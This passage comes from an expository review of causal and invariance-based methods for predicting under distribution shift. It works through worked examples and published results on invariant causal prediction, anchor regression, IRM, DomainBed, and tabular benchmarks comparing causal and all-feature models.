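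A hidden cause of Y is harmless if it is independent of the observed causes, because it only adds noise. A hidden confounder is a bigger problem because it makes E[Y | X] differ from the causal function. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the causal function still minimizes the worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions removes the confounding and none pushes X outside its training range. Going beyond that range requires further assumptions, such as a linear relation.

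The theorem also treats every variable outside S as unreliable, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose there were another effect, X3 = Y + noise, whose mechanism never changed. Then (X1 + X3)/2 would have an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of the causal predictor. But *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that a predictor using the whole stable set can have a higher worst-case error than one using only part of it, and gives a graphical condition under which the whole set is best.

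### Finding causes by testing for invariance

Using the theorem requires knowing the direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for these causes by comparing environments, since the relation between Y and its direct causes should be the same in every environment. In the linear version, their method regresses Y on each possible set of variables and tests, at significance level α, whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. The method returns Ŝ, the intersection of all the sets that pass.

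If S* is the true set of causes, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The true set passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains no variables outside it. The method can therefore test thousands of sets without correcting for their number.

The guarantee covers false discoveries but not missed causes. Suppose the example has two environments, one with b = 1 and one with b = 0.5. Given enough data, {X2} and {X1, X2} fail the test and {X1} passes. But the empty set also passes, because Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the intersection of the passing sets is empty. If X1 also has a higher variance in the second environment, the distribution of Y changes, the empty set fails, and the method returns {X1}. With only one environment, the method returns nothing.

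An empty result is a safe answer to what causes Y, but a poor basis for prediction. In the original example, a predictor that uses no variables would have an error of 2, twice that of one that uses X1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the set that predicts best among those that appear invariant, which gives up the protection of taking the intersection.

The number of sets is also a problem, because it doubles with each additional variable. Peters and colleagues analysed 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils to find causes of obtaining a degree. They treated pupils living near a four-year college and those living farther away as two environments. Of 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had a clear effect across all the sets that passed.

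A more demanding test used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The researchers held back some of the strains to check whether deleting a predicted cause changed the activity of its target. Six of the method's eight predictions were correct, whereas random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time, and none of the four alternative methods got more than two of its top eight right. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, the method made 21 predictions, of which 9 were correct. Eight predictions is also very few, because the criterion for a correct prediction, which includes indirect effects, implies that hundreds of thousands of the roughly nine million possible pairs were real.

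If an environment changes Y's mechanism, the true set of causes fails the test. Often all the other sets fail too, and the method returns nothing. Sometimes a wrong set passes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give up protection against unlimited shifts in return for better predictions under moderate ones. Their method uses an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the model affects, such as the date or an environment label. It divides the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can explain, written P_A(Y − Xᵀb), and the rest. It then chooses

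b^γ = argmin over b of E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

At γ = 0, the method removes the influence of A before fitting. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. Higher values penalise errors that differ systematically between environments. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if A is a valid instrument.

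Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the same directions as those A produces in training, and up to √γ times as large. The result still holds if A directly affects Y or a hidden confounder, but the method can then no longer recover the causal coefficients.

In their main example, the anchor is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden confounder with variance 1:

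X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares gives about 1.67 because high values of X tend to occur with high values of H. In general, b^γ = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which is about 1.29 at γ = 5. If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift v, the mean squared error is (b − 1)²(v² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

| Shift v in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
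|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

Least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts smaller than 2, and anchor regression predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts smaller than about 3.5. The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. If H moves by 2 instead of X, the causal coefficient has an error of 21 and least squares has an error of 10.3. Knowing the true effect of X doesn't help much when the confounder changes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise find that the causal coefficient does worse than least squares under confounder shifts of every size.

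They also tried the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting demand from the weather with the day as the anchor. The best choice of γ for bad days, about 2, reduced the 90th percentile of the daily error by 10% compared with least squares. For the easiest days, values of γ below 1 were better. Users can't work out from the theorem how large future shifts will be, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by testing on held-out days. This assumes that future days will differ from the training days much as the training days differ from one another.

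### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. In the earlier example with X1 and X2, every variable has mean zero in every environment, so the anchor can't explain any of the error. The penalty is zero, so the method reduces to least squares for any positive γ, even though b may visibly change in the training data.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the approach to changes in variance with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). If L_e(b) is the mean squared error in environment e, and L_0(b) is the smallest of these, DRIG minimises

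L_0(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (L_e(b) − L_0(b)),

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 it is least squares on the reference environment, the one with the smallest error, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, it approaches the causal coefficients if the interventions vary the inputs enough and leave Y and the hidden variables alone.

One of their examples shows how DRIG differs from anchor regression. It has two equally weighted environments, and the second adds a random shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The mean square of this shift is 1.25, or 0.625 averaged over both environments. With γ = 5, DRIG multiplies all of the 0.625 by 5, which protects against shifts in X with a mean square of up to 3.125. Anchor regression multiplies only the 0.125 due to the mean and leaves the 0.5 due to the variance unchanged, which gives a limit of 1.125.

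The standard guarantee for DRIG requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger in any direction than that of any other environment. Changing only b in the earlier example violates this requirement, because each environment then has more noise than the other in some direction. Shen and colleagues also describe a weaker condition.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on the activity of ten genes in human cells, predicting one gene from the other nine. The training data included 11,485 unmodified cells and ten smaller environments, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. The test environments had interventions on genes the model did not observe. DRIG's worst-case error fell as γ increased, and was lower than the worst-case errors of anchor regression and a method that minimises the error in the worst training environment. However, the researchers had selected the 50 test environments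 where least squares fitted to the unmodified cells did worst. The result therefore shows that DRIG helps under large shifts, but not how often such shifts occur.

In a second test, they predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients, training on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG again had the lowest error, while anchor regression did no better than least squares on the pooled data. This is encouraging because the data did not satisfy the requirement for a reference environment, but the test was small and covered only one hospital.

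### When every mechanism changes a little

All these methods look for something that stays fixed, or for a limited set of directions in which the data can shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, consider the case where neither exists. They call a shift sparse if it affects only part of a system, and dense if it consists of many small random changes throughout the system. Dense shifts occur, for example, when a team tries to replicate a study. Even if the team follows the same protocol, small differences in recruitment, timing and measurement can affect every part of the data.

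Their model divides the possible outcomes into m cells that are equally likely in the target population. Each dataset multiplies the probability of every cell by a random positive weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any group of inputs A, the average of Y given that X is in A then moves by a random amount with variance of about

(τ²/m) × Var(Y | X in A) / P(X in A),

where τ² is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. This has the same form as the sampling error from m/τ² observations. With m = 1,000 and τ² = 1, a dataset of a million records would be about as informative as 1,000 records from the target population.

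P(Y | X_S) therefore changes for every set S, including the set of direct causes. With enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject every set. Discarding an effect such as X2 may also be a mistake, because its relation to Y is no more suspect than X1's. In the earlier example, if b varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ordinary predictor's average error would be 0.505, while the causal predictor's would still be 1.

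Jeong and Rothenhäusler weight whole datasets instead of selecting variables. If the datasets shift independently and by similar amounts, averaging K of them divides the expected excess error by K. If some resemble the target more than others, the method chooses weights so that the weighted averages of the inputs match the target's, which requires no labels from the target. When the target was gene activity in one part of the brain's cortex, the method gave a weight of 0.78 to another part of the cortex, 0.17 to the cerebellum and almost nothing to two kinds of fat tissue. The differences in averages between tissues also fitted a normal distribution, as the model predicts.

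In their main test of prediction, they estimated incomes in other American states using data from California, then added data from Puerto Rico. For Washington state, the Puerto Rican records increased the error both when all records had equal weight and under importance weighting, which favours individual records that resemble the target's inputs. The new method gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight and avoided most of this increase. For Texas, some Puerto Rican data helped all three methods, but only the new one kept its low error as more was added. The experiment supports weighting datasets, but it doesn't show that doing so would beat a causal predictor on the same task, because neither of the other two methods selects invariant variables.

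## Can stable features be learned from raw data?

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression work with predefined variables, such as a test score or the activity of a gene. A photograph provides only pixels. The same pixel may show a cow's hide in one picture and sky in the next, so its relation to the label "cow" is of little use on its own. A model that relies on the animal's shape and ignores the grass has to construct both features from the pixels, without labels identifying which one is stable.

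### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The best use of a "grass" feature then differs between the countries, while the best use of a "cow shape" feature should be the same. Formally, IRM solves

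minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e,

where R^e is the expected loss in environment e. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that E[Y | Φ(X)] is the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them.

This problem has two levels. Evaluating one candidate representation requires finding the best classifier for each environment, and every change to the representation changes those classifiers. That is too expensive for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1 and penalises the model if some other multiplier would do better:

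minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ (d/dw R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test of IRM uses MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The shape of a digit therefore predicts its label with at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the test environment.

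| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned mainly colour, and IRM mainly shape. This result depends on the flipped labels, because without them shape would predict the label perfectly, and a flexible network trained in the ordinary way could reach zero training error. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ERM is a sensible choice when some available predictor makes no errors in any environment.

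The 66.9% also depended on the test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRM's settings in the original experiment, including λ, were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment. The result shows that the penalty can make a network rely less on colour, but not that someone could have found the right settings without test data.

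An alternative called risk extrapolation compares errors between environments instead of classifiers. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimise

Σ_e R^e + β Var(R^1, …, R^m),

where m is the number of training environments. In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, whereas a model that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large β therefore favours shape. The method reached 68.7% in the test environment, also with settings tuned on test data. It did better than IRM when the training environments also differed in how often each digit or colour appeared, but poorly when they differed in noise. If one hospital's records contain more mistakes than another's, the only way to equalise the errors may be to make worse predictions at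 the hospital with better records.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be too few even for a simple linear problem. In the earlier example, a risk factor X1 causes the severity of a disease, Y = X1 + noise, and a test result is X2 = bY + noise. Suppose the training environments have b = 1 and b = 0.5. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X2 alone is 2b/(2b² + 1), which happens to be 2/3 in both. (2/3)X2 therefore counts as an invariant predictor under IRM. Its average training error is 1, the same as that of X1, so the objective does not favor the cause. But at b = −1, the error of (2/3)X2 is 6, while that of X1 remains 1.

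The invariance test of Peters and colleagues would reject X2, because its mean squared error is 0.67 in one environment and 1.33 in the other. IRM is designed to ignore that difference so that it can handle environments with different amounts of noise. Risk extrapolation also rejects (2/3)X2, but it accepts X1 + (2/3)X2, which has an error of 1 in both training environments and about 3.7 at b = −1. For both IRM and risk extrapolation, adding a training environment with a third value of b rules out every linear predictor that gives X2 any weight.

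The number of environments required grows with the number of unstable features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which a label y of 1 or −1 determines the averages of two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I), z_e ~ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I), x = f(z_c, z_e).

The parameters for the stable features z_c are the same in every environment, while those for the unstable features z_e vary. If f is linear and there are more training environments than unstable features, then, apart from degenerate cases, the solution to the IRM problem uses only the stable features. If there are no more training environments than unstable features, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only stable ones.

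Such a predictor combines unstable features so that their changes cancel out. Suppose there are two, background colour and image sharpness, each with variance 1. Their averages for the label 1 are 1 and 0.5 in the first environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Their sum averages 1.5 in both environments, so it appears stable. In a new environment with averages of −1 and −0.5, the sum predicts the wrong label. Each additional environment adds one condition that the combination must meet, so ruling out all such combinations requires more environments than unstable features. A photograph may have hundreds of unstable features, but many image datasets have only three or four environments.

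When f is nonlinear, the main issue is how the predictor behaves on inputs unlike the training data, rather than the number of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs resembling the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. In high dimensions, its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero because it uses only stable features on almost all the training data, but it behaves like the ERM solution on almost all the data from a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations are strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem proves that such predictors exist and nearly satisfy the IRMv1 objective, but not that training will find one. It also doesn't apply to Colored MNIST, where the test images have the same two colours as the training images. IRM is therefore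 most likely to work when familiar features appear in new combinations, and the theorem gives little reason to trust it when the features themselves are new.

### What the practical penalty misses

IRMv1 can also fail where the exact IRM problem has the right solution. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs and a label that is 1 or −1. X1 stands for shape and agrees with the label in 90% of cases. X2 stands for colour and agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error of three predictors, each computed from the true distributions rather than from samples.

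| Predictor | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact solution predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to shape and ignores colour. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, because its penalty measures only whether multiplying all predictions by a single number would reduce the loss. When shape and colour both indicate the label 1, the IRMv1 solution predicts 0.956, although the average label in the first environment is 0.946. When shape indicates 1 and colour −1, it predicts 0.294, although the average is 0.385. Scaling up all the predictions would reduce the second error and increase the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. The same happens in the other training environment, so the penalty is zero.

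Neither more data nor more environments of the same kind would help. Kamath and colleagues prove that adding any number of environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time does not change IRMv1's solution. When they trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original version, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM across random settings, but choosing the settings by the training objective gave a model with a higher test loss than one that always predicts zero.

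### Why the right penalty depends on causal direction

IRM requires the distribution of the label given the features to stay the same, which can rule out a good feature. This requirement would exclude the medical test discussed earlier, because P(disease | positive) differed between the two clinics, even though P(result | disease) was the same at both. It would also exclude a constant prediction, because the prevalence differs, so the exact problem has no solution.

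In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) instead require that predictions not change with an attribute Z that should not matter, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a reviewer's rating from the text. If X(z) is the text that would have existed with Z set to z, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Nobody observes both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues derive what the requirement implies for observed data, which depends on whether the label causes the text.

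In film reviews, the rating Y and the genre Z both affect the text, and a reviewer's taste may affect both rating and genre. A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that genre does not affect. These parts are connected to genre through the path text ← rating ← taste → genre. Conditioning on the rating blocks this path, so predictions should be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

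Suppose instead that Y is whether readers vote a product review helpful and Z is whether the review is positive, so the text affects the label. If some types of product attract both positive reviews and helpful votes, the path runs text → votes ← product type → sentiment. The votes are a collider, so the path is blocked unless one conditions on them. Predictions should therefore be independent of sentiment across all reviews, not separately among helpful and unhelpful ones. If the correlation instead arises because somebody selected the reviews by votes and sentiment, the conditional version applies again, provided that sentiment has no real bearing on helpfulness.

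Each version penalizes the difference between two distributions of predictions. The marginal penalty compares all reviews with Z = 0 to all with Z = 1, while the conditional penalty compares them separately for each value of Y. Using the wrong penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose that comedies and horror films are equally common, and that 70% of comedies and 30% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect classifier would predict good ratings more often for comedies, so it would incur the marginal penalty. To bring that penalty to zero, a classifier would have to get at least 20% of the reviews wrong.

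Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT, a language model they trained further on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the review's score. The score affects the text, so under the theory, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. With that penalty, changing the marks altered the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the models predicted whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. Product category also affects the text, and the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swaps than ordinary training did.

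The conditional penalty also helped with a correlation that already existed in the data. MNLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs, and pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are much more likely to be labeled "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.

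These methods need only one environment, but they require a record of Z, or of something close to it, and knowledge of the causal direction. The independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a model can satisfy them on average and still change its prediction when someone edits a particular review.

### Several pictures of one object

Pictures of the same object under different conditions come closer to the missing counterfactuals. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen divide the features of an image into core features, whose distribution given the label is stable, and style features such as brightness, posture or image quality. They do not need to know which environment an image came from, or even what the style features are. They need an identifier showing that, for example, two photographs are of the same person. The method groups images with the same label and identifier and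 minimises

average loss + λ × average over groups of Var(f(X) | Y, ID).

In their model, the label and the identity together determine the core features, so any variation in f within a group must come from style. Only a small fraction of the images need identifiers, because the penalty on those groups also affects the predictions for the rest. A larger penalty protects against larger changes in style, much as a larger γ does in anchor regression.

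The grouping protects only against styles that vary within groups. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's example of glasses and image quality, a blurred and a sharp photograph of the same person would help, but two equally blurred ones would not. They report substantial gains in accuracy under changes in image quality, brightness and colour. A user can sometimes create the pairs by editing images or using a generative model, though the model may add errors.

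### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new environments, each tested under its own conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets using a common procedure called DomainBed. Besides Colored MNIST, the datasets included PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object) and Terra Incognita (pictures of wild animals from cameras at different locations). For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

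With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, which aligns the means and covariances of features across environments, reached 67.2%, and IRM reached 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of three ways of choosing the settings. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets where the study compared them, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning.

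The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method, especially on Colored MNIST:

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ERM | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

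The Colored MNIST figures are averages over all three possible test environments. IRM has a large advantage on this dataset only when the settings are chosen using data from the test environment. Even then, IRM's overall average is slightly higher than ERM's only because of Colored MNIST. Across the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

This is strong evidence against using IRM by default on problems like these, but weaker evidence against its theory. In all the datasets except Colored MNIST, a new environment mostly changes how the images look and probably doesn't change which label is right for a given image. Krueger and colleagues note that methods that only promote invariant prediction should have no advantage over ERM under such covariate shifts. Their method did about as well as ERM on the four DomainBed datasets they tried.

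The results are evidence against the specialised methods more than against robustness as a goal, because a larger network and more varied training images probably did raise accuracy on datasets such as PACS. For the five datasets that do not consist of handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters and is very small by 2026 standards. The methods could rank differently with large models pretrained on images from the web. Such models also make the benchmark harder to interpret, because the cartoons and sketches in PACS are not a new environment for a model pretrained on many similar images.

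### When data reveal the latent causes

Causal representation learning aims to recover the variables that produced an image, which is more than a model needs for good accuracy. A small example shows why ordinary data are not enough. Two hidden quantities, A and B, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. One sensor records A + B and another records A − B. The two readings are uncorrelated and each has variance 2, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish this setup from one in which each sensor measures a separate, independent quantity.

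An intervention on one hidden quantity can identify both A and B. If the variance of A rises to 3, the variance of each reading rises by 2, and so does the covariance between them. The quantity that changed must therefore affect both sensors equally and in the same direction, so A is proportional to the sum of the readings. B is then proportional to their difference, since it was independent of A. With more hidden quantities of this kind, if each intervention changes the variance of only one, all but one of the quantities need an intervention. A single environment that changes all the variances by different factors would also be enough.

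These conclusions assume that the sensors are linear. If the sensors can be nonlinear, infinitely many alternative accounts fit the original data. For example, rotating each point (A, B) around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Identifying the hidden quantities then requires more varied interventions or further assumptions about the sensors.

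Prediction only requires separating the causes of the label from its effects, but invariance across the training environments does not guarantee even that. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, show that a representation containing only some of the causes can be invariant across these environments and then fail when an omitted cause shifts. They add a second representation for environment-specific features and require the two to be independent given the label. In their causal model, combining this condition with invariance recovers all the causes if the two representations together keep all the information about the label.

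That result assumes a known causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the structure as well. They consider three possibilities, each with its own condition on the features Φ(X) and the environment E:

- Φ(X) is independent of E given Y, if the label causes the features.
- Y is independent of E given Φ(X), if the features cause the label and a hidden confounder acts through the features.
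- Φ(X) is independent of E, if a hidden confounder affects both the label and some of the other features.

The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. The criterion must include accuracy because a constant representation trivially satisfies the first and last conditions. The training environments must also differ in enough ways to distinguish the three structures.

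Behnam and Wang report that the method recovers the true structure in synthetic data and in data simulated from established causal networks, and that it achieves state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS and two other DomainBed datasets. Only the synthetic and simulated data can test whether the method finds the right structure, because their true structure is known. The latent causes of the DomainBed images are unknown, and a method can gain accuracy on those images without finding them.

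## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

Experts can judge which columns in a table of survey answers are causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024) used such judgments to test causal prediction directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. They sorted the features by causal role in 16 classification tasks with data from several environments, then compared models trained on the causes with models trained on all features.

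### Sixteen tasks and four kinds of feature

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts, such as a change of region when predicting income.

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. Their wider set, the arguably causal features, also includes features that plausibly affect the label and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the label. The remaining features have no plausible effect on the label.

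One task is to predict whether a survey respondent has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Of the 25 features, four count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13 are arguably causal, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also increase weight. The six anticausal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

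The worst-case theorem for causal predictors requires all the direct causes, and the four features used for diabetes are clearly not all of its causes. The arguably causal set comes closer, but in some tasks it contains almost every feature, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis. It leaves out a larger share of the features for income (where it contains 15 of 23) and college completion (34 of 118).

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They also tried five causal methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. They tuned each method for 50 rounds and chose the best model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main comparison involved 42,000 models.

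### More features, better accuracy

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models with only strictly causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.

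When the environment changed, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than strictly causal models in seven tasks. Strictly causal models lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common label. Models with all the features and those with arguably causal features had indistinguishable drops in accuracy in 15 tasks.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same feature groups on several of the TableShift datasets. The table shows each group's average percentage accuracy in the training environments and in new ones.

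| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |

With XGBoost, models using only the strictly causal features lost 11.3 points in new environments, while those using the full set lost 8.2. The arguably causal features came within 0.3 points of the full set, and slightly outperformed it with the neural network. Models therefore predict badly when limited to near-certain causes, but lose little compared with the full set when they also use arguable causes.

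These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which may be unfair to IRM because it is so sensitive to tuning. But Nastl and Hardt tuned the causal methods, and in all eight tasks none of them improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. They suggest that the causal methods may have found similar features or may have predicted poorly.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) gives results for individual tasks. Its models are short lists of yes-or-no rules. The causal version rejects a rule if the label still depends on the environment among the cases the rule would settle.

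| Task | Accuracy, ordinary rules | Accuracy, invariant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 81% | 81% |
| Income | 73% | 68% |
| Online school exercises | 93% | 89% |
| College completion | 92% | 89% |
| Hospital readmission | 62% | 54% |
| Use of health care | 73% | 66% |

The invariant rules used more causal features than the ordinary ones in four of the six datasets. The training and test data were random halves of the same records, so the results show how much invariance reduces performance when there is no shift. They do not test whether it improves performance in a new environment.

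More surprisingly, adding anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anticausal features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new environments. They may carry information about unmeasured influences on the label, like the test result in the earlier example.

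### Could mistakes in the sorting explain the result?

Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 460,000 models to see whether the errors mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. With one exception, no subset of the causal features and no random subset clearly beat the full set in new environments. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight.

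The exception was predicting whether a pupil solves an online exercise. Every subset of features that beat the full set lacked the one recording which skill the exercise tested, such as rounding. This doesn't support selecting features by causality, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation. Schools may teach skills in different orders, which would make the same skill easy for pupils at one school and hard for those at another.

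Algorithms that look for causes in the data did not select better predictors. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of independence, did so in four of 14. For unemployment, PC chose the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

### Unstable causes and stable correlations

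The worst-case theorem also requires the mechanism that generates the label to stay the same. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that this assumption fails in these data. They examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift for three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the features with the largest concept shift were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public health insurance. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. A model restricted to the supposed causes would therefore drop many stable features and keep many unstable ones.

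This explains the result well, but it does not make causal selection more useful. Experts chose these features with the help of published research, and a practitioner would probably choose similar ones. A shift in one feature's relation to the label also does not prove that the mechanism changed. For example, the share of 30-year-olds with public insurance may differ between two states because 30-year-olds earn more in one of them, even if people of the same age and income are equally likely to have it in both.

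Machlanski and colleagues also simulate data from

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1, the model with all the features predicts better. When s changes to −1, the causal model does. The break-even point is easy to calculate if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 1. With B = ‖b‖², the causal model's mean squared error is 1 + s²B and the full model's is 1 + (1 − s)²B. The two are equal at s = 1/2, so omitting the non-causal features pays only if they lose more than half their strength.

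The simulation shows that a model should avoid features whose relation to the label changes. It shows less about causes, because if we read the formula as a structural equation, r is itself a cause of y, with an effect that changes. By the same calculation, omitting x would be better if x were the unstable feature.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. Their main illustration is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose poorer school districts provide more tutoring. U is a district's level of hardship, X is a pupil's hours of tutoring, and Y is a test score, all relative to some baseline:

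X = U + N_X

Y = X − 2U + N_Y

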